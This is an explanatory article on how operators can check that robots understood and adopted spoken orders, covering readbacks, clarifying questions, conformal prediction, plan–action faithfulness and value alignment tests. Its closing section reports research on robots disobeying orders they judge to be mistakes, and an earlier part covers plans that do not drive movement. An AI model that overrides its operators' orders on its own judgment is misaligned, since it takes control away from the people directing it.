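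Each participant did every task three times, once with a robot that changed its behavior and gave spoken replies, once with a robot that changed its behavior without replying, and once with a robot that paused and then carried on as before. They then rated the experience on seven-point scales. The spoken replies significantly raised participants' confidence that the robot had understood them and their sense of knowing what had changed. The replies did not significantly affect how much participants felt in control or how successful they thought the task had been. All 18 preferred the version that replied, although one expected the confirmations to become annoying with long use.

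The most useful result for verification came from the robot that ignored requests. In the scratching task, people could see that it hadn't moved towards the target and rated its success very low. In the wiping task, at least three-quarters of its ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, and they did not differ significantly from those of the robot that adjusted its pressure. Some participants reported feeling changes in force that had not occurred.

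People who have just asked for a change may therefore be poor judges of whether they got it. A false spoken confirmation could make this worse, but the study had no condition in which the robot announced a change it didn't make. Each participant also attended only one session, and according to another version of the paper, the method assumes the person stays still.

Even an accurate sentence can leave out a lot. If someone asks the robot to double its speed near their elbow, the increase fades with distance. The robot moves twice as fast at the elbow, about 1.6 times as fast 7 centimetres away, and only about 1.1 times as fast 14 centimetres away. "I'm moving twice as fast around your elbow" is a fair summary, but a person who wanted the whole forearm done faster wouldn't learn from it that the speed over most of the forearm had hardly changed.

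### Previews and readable movement

Two of the people who tried Distill wanted to see how the robot would respond before they committed. A simulation can show this on a screen, while a headset can draw the planned movement over the real room, so the viewer doesn't have to match a picture to the furniture. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) had 32 people judge whether planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table. The participants were faster and more accurate with the headset than with a flat screen or no preview.

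A robot can also show its interpretation through the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two qualities that people had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion. The paper's experiments supported the claim that the two can conflict.

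Suppose a red book lies just to the right of a blue one. A straight reach for the red book is predictable, but its first half looks much like a reach for the blue one. If that first half is only 1.2 times as likely when the arm is going for the red book as when it is going for the blue one, an observer who started at 50% should now be about 55% sure that the goal is the red book (1.2/2.2). If the arm instead swings out to the right, and that movement is nine times as likely for the red book, the observer should be 90% sure (9/10). The wider path takes longer and looks odd to someone who already knew the goal.

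Legible motion comes too late for some purposes, since the arm has to move before anyone can read it. The motion can show which object the robot has chosen, but it reveals very little about a constraint that applies later. The robot also needs an explicit goal to exaggerate its movement towards that goal.

More recent previews look much more realistic. REALM, another system in Quartey's dissertation, stores a scene as a large set of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from any angle. After planning to move an object, it shifts the object's blobs to the planned position, and an image-generation model fills in what the move would uncover. REALM uses this updated scene as the starting point for the next order. In the test, the first order was to move a ball from under a garden table to beside a conifer, and REALM had to find it there for the next order.

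The test used a scene captured from a real garden, but the robot's movements were simulated and the later images were synthetic. Quartey warns that a realistic picture does not prove that the path is free of collisions or that the robot has the right object. If the robot had dropped the ball halfway, a preview built only on the plan would still show the ball beside the conifer. Some pixels would also be the image model's estimate of what lay behind the ball, and an operator can't tell these from photographed ones by looking.

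### When is the readback the plan itself?

The robots described here differ a good deal in how directly the readback is connected to the program that moves the robot.

LIMP's display is the most closely connected to the robot's plan. LIMP uses fixed rules to translate the automaton that its planner follows into English subgoals, so a wrong subgoal in the automaton should also appear on the screen. The connection is weaker during grasping, because the robot takes a new photograph when it reaches the toy and searches the photograph for the toy again. If two green toys are in view, the gripper may pick up the one that the operator didn't approve on the map. LIMP also assumes that the scene hasn't changed since the robot mapped it, so a plan can go out of date while the operator is reading it.

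In the Carnegie Mellon robot, one language model writes both the change to the movement and the sentence describing it. The two should usually agree, but no rule derives the sentence from the change. They can also differ because the robot later limits the arm's speed to 10 centimetres a second, and the description of the movement given to the model omits the arm's speed. If the arm is already moving at 6 centimetres a second, the robot can announce that it is moving twice as fast when the limit allows only about 1.7 times that speed. A program that wrote the sentence from the final movement, after applying the limit, would avoid this.

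The connection between how a robot describes its task and how it moves is weakest when a chatbot writes the description and a separate vision-language-action model drives the arm. Even a perfect paraphrase then shows only that the chatbot understood the order.

An operator can test whether the planner uses the displayed interpretation by editing it. For example, the operator could change the target on the screen from the red book to the blue one, leaving the original order as it was. A planner that works from the displayed description will then produce a different plan. If the plan stays the same, the display only reports an interpretation, which can still be useful, but somebody has to check separately how often it matches what the robot does.

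## When should a robot ask a question before acting?

A readback takes the operator's attention on every order, including the many that the robot has understood. A robot could instead ask only when it has some reason to doubt its interpretation, but it then needs a threshold for how much doubt justifies a question. If it confirms every order, the operator may find it quicker to do small jobs by hand, and will probably start saying yes without listening. A robot that never asks will eventually carry out an order that it misread or should have refused.

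### Putting a price on each mistake

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats the decision as a comparison of expected costs. CATWAY is a program that checks each order before a robot acts, and chooses whether the robot should execute it, ask about it or refuse it. An order may be clear, ambiguous (it has several readings that lead to different actions), infeasible (it needs something the robot lacks) or unsafe (it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority). Each combination has a cost:

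| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties reflect Derner's preferences, not measurements, and an operator can change them. A needless question about a clear order has a penalty of 1 unit. Asking about an unsafe order has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then give in. Giving in has a penalty of 20 and a 1 in 20 chance of happening, which adds 20 × 1/20 = 1 to the penalty for asking.

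The robot doesn't know which column it is in, so it weights the costs by probability. Suppose it estimates that an order is clear with probability 0.80, ambiguous with 0.15, infeasible with 0.03 and unsafe with 0.02:

- Execute: 0.15 × 5 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.24
- Ask: 0.80 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.87
- Refuse: 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.65

The robot asks, even though the order is probably clear. It would act if the probabilities were 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, because the expected loss would then be 0.63 for executing the order and 0.93 for asking.

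For 100 orders in the proportions given by the second set of numbers, a robot that always executes receives a total penalty of 63, and one that always asks receives 93. A robot that chose correctly every time would receive no penalty. Never asking is better than always asking here, but nearly a third of its penalty comes from one unsafe order.

With this table, the robot should execute only if

p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe).

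If the only doubt is whether the order is ambiguous, the robot needs to be more than 83% sure that it is clear before acting without a question. If the only doubt is about safety, the robot needs to be about 95% sure that the order is safe. In a workplace where the penalty for executing an unsafe order is 100 instead of 20, the last weight rises from 18 to 98, and the robot in the second example would ask.

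*PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people over many steps, uses a simpler measure, accuracy divided by (1 + questions per step). A robot that gets 80% of steps right without asking scores 0.80. One that gets 95% right but asks a question at every fourth step scores 0.76, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes. That ranking may be fair if the mistakes are trivial, but the formula gives every mistake the same weight, whether the robot brings the wrong napkin or starts a fire.

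### Where the probabilities come from

CATWAY gives a language model the order and a written description of the scene, the robot's skills and the safety rules. The model classifies the order ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and rates the order's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once, each from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines the ten classifications and the ratings into four probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 household orders with known labels and left it unchanged for all the tests.

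The ratings matter because the vote is often unanimous, which gives the program little information. Suppose all ten answers are "clear". A program that uses only the vote must still give the other conditions some probability, so it might estimate p(clear) as (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν) and each of the others as ν/(10 + 4ν), where ν is a number fitted on past orders. Under the rule above, the robot executes only if 10 + ν > 25ν, or ν < 0.417. For Gemma 4, one of the models in the test, the fitted value was 0.447 when the model ran without a reasoning step. The vote-only program therefore asked about every clear order in all the tests. With a value of 0.398, it would have executed those with unanimous "clear" votes.

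Derner tested three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The test orders came from households, from two new settings (a factory cell and a delivery robot in a research building) and from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home orders by other researchers. These are the average costs per order:

| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
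| Vote only | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Model chooses, knowing the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model chooses, without the costs | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe orders with any model, even after a scripted person had confirmed them with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." For a single model, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Models that were given the costs directly executed unsafe orders in only five of 852 decisions, a difference too small to show that CATWAY is safer. Giving the model the costs also takes one answer per order, compared with eleven for CATWAY, and outside the household set it did about as well as CATWAY for four of the six model set-ups.

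CATWAY's caution also led it to execute fewer of the clear household orders, 72% compared with 92% for the model that chose without the costs. Only 41% of the household test orders were clear. The share is presumably much higher in a real home, so needless questions would make up more of the total cost there. The tests were also entirely in text, without any robot moving.

### KnowNo and its guarantee

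An operator may find it easier to say how often the robot must be right than to price every mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo around such a target. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. With a target of 85%, it works roughly like this:

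1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the right next step in each.
2. They record the language model's confidence in each right step, rank the 400 values from highest to lowest, and use the 341st as the threshold.
3. For a new order, the model proposes four possible steps. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives its confidence in each of the five.
4. The program keeps every option that reaches the threshold.
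5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the order is "place the bowl in the microwave", the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the threshold is 0.20. If the model's confidence is 0.85 for the plastic bowl and 0.10 for the metal one, only the plastic bowl passes the threshold, so the robot acts. If the values are 0.55 and 0.35, both options stay in the set and the robot asks.

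The 341st value works because the new situation is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 401. The chance that it is in the first 341 places is 341/401, just over 85%. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

This method works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans were again correct in 87% of trials, but the robot would have asked for help in 86%.

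The guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that the robot can perform it. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the model has a correct description of the objects and that the person answers correctly. Because the guarantee is an average across orders, it can hide failures on hard ones. If one order in ten is hard, a robot could get every hard order wrong and still meet a target of 85% by getting 94.5% of the others right.

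### When new orders differ from the old ones

The ranking argument fails if new orders come from a different mix of situations than the calibration orders did. Suppose an operator calibrates the robot in a kitchen, gets a threshold of 0.20, and moves the robot to a workshop, where the model assigns less than 0.20 confidence to the right step for 40% of orders. The set will then include the right step for only 60% of orders. The robot would show no sign of this, because it would keep comparing confidence with the same threshold.

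Changing the model's settings can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests in which the settings during calibration differed from those in use. With a target of 70%, the smallest of three models fell to about 60% in the worst mismatch, while the two larger ones stayed close to the target. An operator who compresses a model to fit the robot's computer should therefore recalibrate it.

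Losing the guarantee doesn't always make a robot perform badly. Derner also tested a KnowNo-style conformal rule calibrated only on household orders. Its penalty was 0.053 per order in the two new settings and 0.105 on TRUST-NAV, about the same as CATWAY's. But the models found the new settings easier than the household orders, so this is weak evidence about harder settings.

Later systems relax different assumptions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a check of whether the step is feasible. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction that covers changes up to a certain size, which someone must choose before seeing the new place. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies calls for help by vision-language-action models and includes tests with moved and unfamiliar objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds.

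Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their system samples several movements from the robot's own control model, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words, such as a block ending up in the back right hole. A second model compares these descriptions with the order and can also choose "none of the above". Conformal prediction then narrows the options. If one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question such as "Did you want it on the left or right?" That question wouldn't help a robot that can't put the block in either hole, so if only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction.

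### What people leave unsaid

People leave out a lot when they give orders, so a robot that asked about every omission would rarely start work. Xu and Wu (2026) measured these omissions in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*. They showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and had them write what they would say to another person to get the same result, which produced 750 instructions.

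The instructions grew much more slowly than the tasks, from an average of 9.1 words for tasks with one action to 15.8 for tasks with three or more. The share of actions, objects and destinations that people mentioned in some form fell from 95% to 74%. The share that they named directly, leaving nothing to infer from the scene, fell from 89% to 27%.

Xu and Wu sorted the omissions into three categories: the content of the task, the reference to objects and places, and the way several actions are combined. They then gave three robot models different versions of the same orders across 120 simulated tasks. The results for π0.5, the strongest of the three, were:

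| What the order leaves implicit | Example | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the action, with the outcome stated | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 4.5 |
| Content: the action and outcome, with only the purpose stated | "I want the objects sorted by color." | 15.2 |
| Reference: which object or place, though the scene settles it | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Reference: an object or place, left out entirely | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away." | 11.1 |
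| Combination: separate actions, grouped under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Combination: separate actions, replaced by a description of the set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |

The models did fairly well when they could find the missing detail in the scene. They did much worse when they had to infer the purpose, fill in a missing destination or break a general order into separate actions. The robot should mainly ask about gaps like these. Only a person can supply a missing destination, but a planning program could often split "all the yellow objects" into separate steps without a question.

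Even when the instructions stated everything, π0.5 succeeded in only 38% of runs, so filling every gap wouldn't make these robots reliable. All three models did better when they received the steps one at a time. The students also wrote for a human listener, as Xu and Wu intended, and people may be more explicit with a robot.

### Questions that separate the possible meanings

A robot that decides to ask needs a question whose answer depends on what the operator meant. The hospital robot should ask, "May I pass through the ward on the way to the cleaning station?" Restating the order would not help, because the order fits both readings.

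A question's information gain is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty left afterwards. Suppose there are four equally likely books, two red, one blue and one white, each with a different title. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking about colour gains 1.5 bits, because half the time the answer is red and one bit of uncertainty remains. Asking about the title gains all 2 bits, and asking about size gains nothing if the books are the same size. Asking "Do you want the blue one?" gains about 0.8 bits.

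*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses this measure to choose which feature to ask about. When features tie, the method chooses the one that people remember best. In the paper's survey of 1,200 people, text and colour generally ranked high, and material and size ranked low. A model then writes a short question, such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

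The researchers compared three kinds of question on scenes from a university campus, with online participants giving the answers. Their method identified the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the same model wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when it chose a single feature by itself. The test covered only the first question, in scenes where one good question was enough. The researchers also excluded any object the model had failed to detect. In practice, the book the operator wants may be missing from the robot's list, so the question should allow the answer "none of these".

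Listing the choices also protects against a reflexive yes. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the operator wanting the red book and 0.4 to the blue one, and the operator says yes without listening 30% of the time. If the robot asks "Shall I bring the red one?", it will hear yes in 72% of cases, and one yes in six will be wrong (0.12/0.72). If it asks "The red one or the blue one?", "yes" doesn't answer the question, so the robot will ask again.

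A robot can ask a good question and still get a wrong answer, as happened when a driverless vehicle asked a remote worker for help. The answer is also useful only if it changes what the robot does, which may not happen if the robot's model responds weakly to words.

### The robot that is sure and wrong

A robot that asks only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confidently wrong, which is when a question would help most. In Derner's household test, Gemma 4 without reasoning voted unanimously that 199 orders were clear, but 38 of them were labelled unclear, although some of those labels may be debatable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on three language models that followed instructions for placing pieces. All three asked more often when their own beliefs were more divided. GPT-5 asked in 22.3% of the turns where a recorded worker had placed the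 wrong picture piece and in 11.1% of the turns where the worker had been right. Its questions were better timed than random questions would have been, but it asked nothing in most of the turns where a question might have prevented an error. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show whether their questions were well timed.

A model that asks more often isn't necessarily better at judging when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on software agents, reports that methods that ask about vague requests at similar rates can differ a good deal in how accurately they judge whether a question is necessary.

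Calibration partly protects against a model that is confident but wrong, because it uses the model's record as well as its confidence. Suppose that in 40 of the 400 calibration cases the model gives the right option a confidence of only 0.03 and a wrong one 0.95. With a target of 95%, the threshold has to fall to 0.03 or lower. Both options then stay in the set and the robot asks, though it will also ask about many orders it had understood correctly. With a target of 85%, the threshold can stay well above 0.03, and the robot will carry out the wrong option in all such cases without asking. Calibration limits how often this happens, but the operator has to choose a strict enough target and accept the extra questions.

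A second source of evidence can also help decide whether the robot should ask. In CATWAY, the robot may ask a question even after a unanimous vote if ambiguity or risk is rated high. But the ratings come from the same model as the vote, so a fact the model missed may affect both. A separate sensor or a fixed rule is less likely to share the mistake.

The most dependable approach is to require confirmation for some actions, however sure the robot is. Lindes and Skiker describe an agent that can ask its human partner to confirm a course of action before it acts. An operator could require this for anything hard to undo, such as throwing things away or heating them, and let the robot use its own estimates for the rest. The operator can then check a random sample of the orders the robot carried out without asking, since all its confident mistakes will be among those orders.

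## How can one tell that a robot has adopted the task it says it accepted?

A robot can ask a good question, get a clear answer, state the right plan and then do something else. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) now write a short plan before the robot moves, so an operator can compare the plan with the movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated robot that was told to "Put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket". It wrote that it now needed to pick up the soup, but then grasped the cream cheese.

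On ten familiar tasks, the robot's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. An operator could have read and approved a correct plan and still got the wrong object.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

Wu and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, leaves the robot's model as it is and checks its movements before the arm makes them:

1. The model writes its next subgoal, such as picking up the soup.
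2. From that text and the camera images, it generates ten possible sequences of movements, which differ because the model's output is partly random.
3. A simulator works out where each sequence would lead, up to the moment when the model would write its next subgoal.
4. GPT-4o, a commercial model that handles text and images, compares the predicted final picture with the subgoal and answers yes or no.
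5. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, depending on its training data. The check also helped with new combinations of familiar steps, such as putting A and C in a basket after practising with A and B together and C separately. On such tasks, success was up to 15 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. Success stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the orders, but fell to 45% when they changed the camera angle and the background, still well above the next best method.

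The check can only choose among the movements the model proposes. If each proposal has a 30% chance of reaching the subgoal, ten independent proposals will include at least one that does 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). If a strange camera angle cuts each proposal's chance to 3%, that figure falls to 26%.

A "yes" from the checker also becomes less trustworthy as the share of good proposals falls. If the checker approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, and 30% of all proposals are good, then 79% of the approved movements are good. This drops to 22% when only 3% of proposals are good. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o made mistakes about fine contact between the gripper and an object, and about scenes where one object hid another.

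These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the predictions came from copies of the simulator the robot was working in. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of how the world responds, or a detailed digital copy of the room, and errors in either would affect the check. The check also compares the movement with the robot's own plan, not with the operator's order, so if the plan names the wrong soup, SEAL will help the robot fetch the wrong soup. The operator therefore still needs a readback of the plan.

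### A plan can match the movement without causing it

Even when a robot's plan matches its movement, the plan may not have caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Suppose a driverless car writes that a fallen tree blocks its lane and that the next lane is clear, and then changes lanes. If this explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes only the tree from the picture.

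Researchers examined the Alpamayo family of driving models before and after a round of training that rewarded better driving. An annotator compared the two versions' explanations in 200 scenes and judged whether each fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even where its explanation was no better or was worse. The researchers call the link between explanation and driving inconclusive, and 200 scenes are too few to settle it. But the comparison gives an operator little reason to treat a sensible explanation as proof of what determines the car's path.

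A more direct test is to overwrite the plan inside the model. If an engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right" without changing the camera image, a car that works from its plan should turn right. Editing a robot's displayed interpretation to see whether the planner uses it applies the same idea. But such interventions are generally impractical as a training target, so Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the image, whether the reason follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the reason, and whether the path is consistent with both the reason and the manoeuvre.

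A driving model trained with Pinocchio's scores responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare events that the researchers had edited into pictures. But the researchers point out that a model can pass every consistency check and still compute its movement without using the text. So a mismatch between plan and movement is good evidence of a fault, but a match is only weak evidence that the order determines the movement.

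### Skills that predict their own effects

A robot can also start a task correctly and lose track of it halfway through. PACTS, the system in Quartey's dissertation that generates a movement together with its expected effects, lets a planner follow progress. The planner first works out a sequence of skills that should reach the goal. For the current skill, the model generates a few steps of movement and, for each step, a value between 0 and 1 for conditions such as "the door is open". The robot makes the first movement and takes a new picture, and the model generates both again. A condition counts as true if its value is above 0.5. Once all the skill's intended effects count as true, the planner chooses the next skill based on the updated conditions.

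In a simple two-dimensional simulation, a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push a T-shaped block into line with a marker. While the robot was working on the block, the researchers closed the barrier. The predicted conditions changed, the planner made a new plan, and the robot opened the barrier again before returning to the block, even though it had no demonstration of that recovery to copy.

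PACTS generates the movement and the prediction together because one scene may allow several movements with different results. A separate predictor might describe the result of pushing the block from the left while the arm pushes it from the right. In the best set-up for the two-dimensional task, PACTS had an average score of 1.00 over seven runs, compared with 0.77 for a model that produced movements and predictions separately. Its predictions were 94% accurate, compared with 89% for the other model. The advantage was much less consistent on two more realistic kitchen tasks. In one of the four kitchen set-ups, two separate models scored 0.99 against 0.91 for PACTS, and their predictions were 88% accurate against 82%.

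Quartey also compared the predictions with the simulator's record of what happened after the robot moved, and found close agreement. But on a real robot, the movement and the prediction both depend on the same camera image. If the arm blocks the view of the book, the model may predict that the robot is holding the book and move the robot as though it were. The predictions also cover only the conditions that a developer has listed, so a robot without a condition for spills can spill coffee and still report perfect progress.

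### Has the new order displaced the old one?

Adoption is harder to judge when the robot already has a task. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for operators who change their minds. In one demonstration, a robot was driving to the Beta desk when its operator said, "Actually, go to the Alpha desk," and the robot turned round. Without "actually", the order would normally mean that the robot should go to the Alpha desk after the Beta desk.

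The system looks for eleven expressions that may signal a correction, including "no", "sorry" and "I mean". It then checks that the sentence has a similar structure to the previous order, so that it doesn't mistake "Wait for me to give you the block" for a correction. If the sentence passes, the system replaces the current goal with a new one. It can also handle corrections that state only what has changed. When the robot was fetching a block from the Alpha desk and heard "Actually, use the Beta desk", the system recognised the Beta desk as a location, replaced the Alpha desk with it and kept the rest of the order.

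Sometimes the robot has to undo part of the old task. A robot arm that was assembling a meal of soda, fries and chicken had put the soda on the plate when the operator asked for a different meal of peaches, cereal and milk. The system compared the facts about the plate with the new goal and found that the soda conflicted. It adopted a temporary goal, *not(on(plate, soda))*, removed the soda and started the new meal. This works only if the robot can reverse what it has done, which it can't if, for example, it has broken a glass.

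People usually interpreted corrections the same way the system did. Thirty people read pairs of orders and clicked on a picture to show what they would do, and 997 of their 1,080 decisions (92%) matched the system's. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". The system undid the first move and then moved up, whereas someone who let the first move stand would end up back at the start.

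The robot in these demonstrations says "OK" once it has matched a sentence to an action it can carry out. The operator hears the same "OK" whether the robot has replaced the old errand or added a new one. The operator can tell which it did when the robot turns away from the Beta desk, but if both desks are down the same corridor, its first movements fit either interpretation. With a reply such as "I'll skip the Beta desk and go to the Alpha desk", the operator would know before the turn, provided that the program generates the reply from the robot's current list of goals.

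An interruption can also change an order without replacing it. Suppose a robot is making coffee:

| The operator says | What should happen to the coffee order | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| "Make tea instead." | The robot drops it. | Tea is the only task. |
| "Wash the cup first." | The robot suspends it, then resumes. | Coffee is waiting, with its remaining steps listed. |
| "Use another cup." | The robot keeps it but changes one object. | Coffee is still the task, with an outline round the new cup. |
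| "Then bring me the newspaper." | The robot finishes it before starting the next. | Coffee comes first and the newspaper second. |

Language models often get these distinctions wrong. For *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) collected 484 messages that four researchers typed while directing a virtual household robot, which paused after every action so that they could interrupt it. Two models then had to translate each message into the exact sequence of actions, with the exact objects. When each prompt included ten similar examples, gpt-5-mini was right 67% of the time and Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that could run on the robot itself, 61%.

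| When the operator spoke | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot had successfully finished a task | 74% | 71% |
| Partway through a task, after a successful action | 50% | 50% |
| Partway through a task, after a failed action | 42% | 30% |

In one exchange, the robot was holding an egg and about to put it on the counter when the operator typed "actually take it to the pot". The model the researchers used during data collection planned to pick up the egg again before placing it in the pot. The scoring counts this as a complete failure, although the mistake might only have delayed the robot. Each of the last two groups also had fewer than 40 sentences, so their percentages could easily be off by 15 points.

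The models did better when they had less to rewrite. For many interruptions, the researchers let the model answer with a marker that meant "continue the old plan from here", and an ordinary program filled in the remaining steps. When the model had to write out every step, accuracy on interruptions after a successful action fell from 50% to 24% for gpt-5-mini and from 50% to 21% for Qwen3-4B. Keeping the old plan outside the language model also lets the operator compare the resumed steps with the original ones to see whether any are missing.

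All of this assumes that the robot has a stored goal that the correction can replace. A VLA without one may process the words of a correction but continue acting much as before, as the experiments with reversed advice suggest.

### Testing the trade-offs that an order leaves open

A robot may switch from the old order to the new one and still carry it out in a way the operator wouldn't accept. "Take this to the ward" doesn't specify how much time the robot should spend to avoid a crowded corridor. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how a person could check such trade-offs with a few questions, in a kind of driving test for robots.

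They describe what a person wants with a reward function *R*, which gives every situation a score. A robot's policy π, its way of choosing actions, is ε-value aligned with the person if

V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

V*_R(s) is the highest total score anyone could expect starting from s, and V^π_R(s) is the total the robot would achieve. Both totals use the person's scores. The robot is aligned if its behaviour never falls short of the best possible by more than ε, and exactly aligned if ε is zero. The robot's own scores can differ from the person's, as long as they lead to equally good actions.

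A test is a set of questions that aligned robots should pass and misaligned robots should fail, within chosen error rates. The aim is to find the smallest such set. To prove that a short test works, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, in the sense that it always acts to maximise some reward. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share, such as minutes spent and metres of crowd crossed:

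R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a situation and w lists the weight of each. The tester can then show the robot two routes and ask which it prefers. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the features added up along each route, a preference for B means that

w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0.

Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. The right questions leave only weights that would lead the robot to act as the person wants.

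### What one choice of route reveals

Suppose route A takes 4 minutes and includes 30 metres through a crowd. Route B takes 9 minutes and avoids the crowd. Let each minute cost the robot 1 unit and each metre of crowd cost it *c* units. Route A then costs 4 + 30c and route B costs 9. If the robot prefers B,

9 < 4 + 30c, so c > 5/30 = 1/6.

This robot therefore treats a metre of crowd as worse than a sixth of a minute (10 seconds) of travel. (If it rated the two routes equally, it could choose either, so strictly the answer shows "at least 10 seconds".) The choice doesn't show how much worse. Robots with c = 0.2 and c = 20 would both choose B, but the second would spend up to 100 minutes going round a crowd 5 metres deep.

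A second question can set an upper limit. Route C takes 4 minutes with 10 metres of crowd, and route D takes 14 minutes with none. If the robot prefers C, then 4 + 10c < 14, so c is less than 1. The two answers together predict some later choices but not others:

| Choice the robot meets later | Extra minutes per metre of crowd avoided | What the two answers predict |
|---|---|---|
| A 2-minute detour round 20 metres of crowd | 0.1 | It takes the detour. |
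| A 6-minute detour round 12 metres of crowd | 0.5 | Either is possible. |
| A 15-minute detour round 10 metres of crowd | 1.5 | It goes through the crowd. |

If the building offers only choices like the first and the last, the test needs only two questions, because any remaining difference between robots would never affect what they do there. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot has to cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any rational robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

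The route example also depends on its assumptions. A robot whose reward increases with travel time would choose B even if crowds had no effect on that reward. The tester could detect this by offering two equally crowded routes with different travel times. A feature that the tester hasn't thought of is harder to rule out. If the robot prefers B because route A has poor Wi-Fi, its answer doesn't show whether crowds affect its reward. The robot's answers must also come from the same reward that controls its movement.

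Brown and colleagues also tried their method in a driving simulation, where they built tests from a person's preferences between pairs of routes. When a program with known preferences stood in for the person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. People can be inconsistent about what they want, and a test built from their answers may reflect that.

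### When should a robot depart from an order?

A robot that shares the operator's goals may have reason to disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always follows a person's orders with one that treats orders as evidence about what the person wants and decides each time whether to obey. Because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, the second robot can always do better if it has a perfect model of the person's preferences.

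Suppose a robot's experience suggests that its operator wants the quiet route on 99% of trips, and the operator names the wrong route by mistake 2% of the time. The operator now orders the crowded route. The probability that the operator wants the crowded route and says so is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, while the probability that the operator wants the quiet route but names the crowded one is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The order is therefore about twice as likely to be a mistake as to be what the operator wants. If the operator wanted the quiet route on only 90% of trips, the chance of a mistake would be about 16%, and the robot should obey.

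But the operator may have information that the robot lacks, for instance that a pipe has burst in the quiet corridor. If the robot's model has no feature for wet floors, it will treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, while robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient. They suggest giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few, so that it errs towards obedience.

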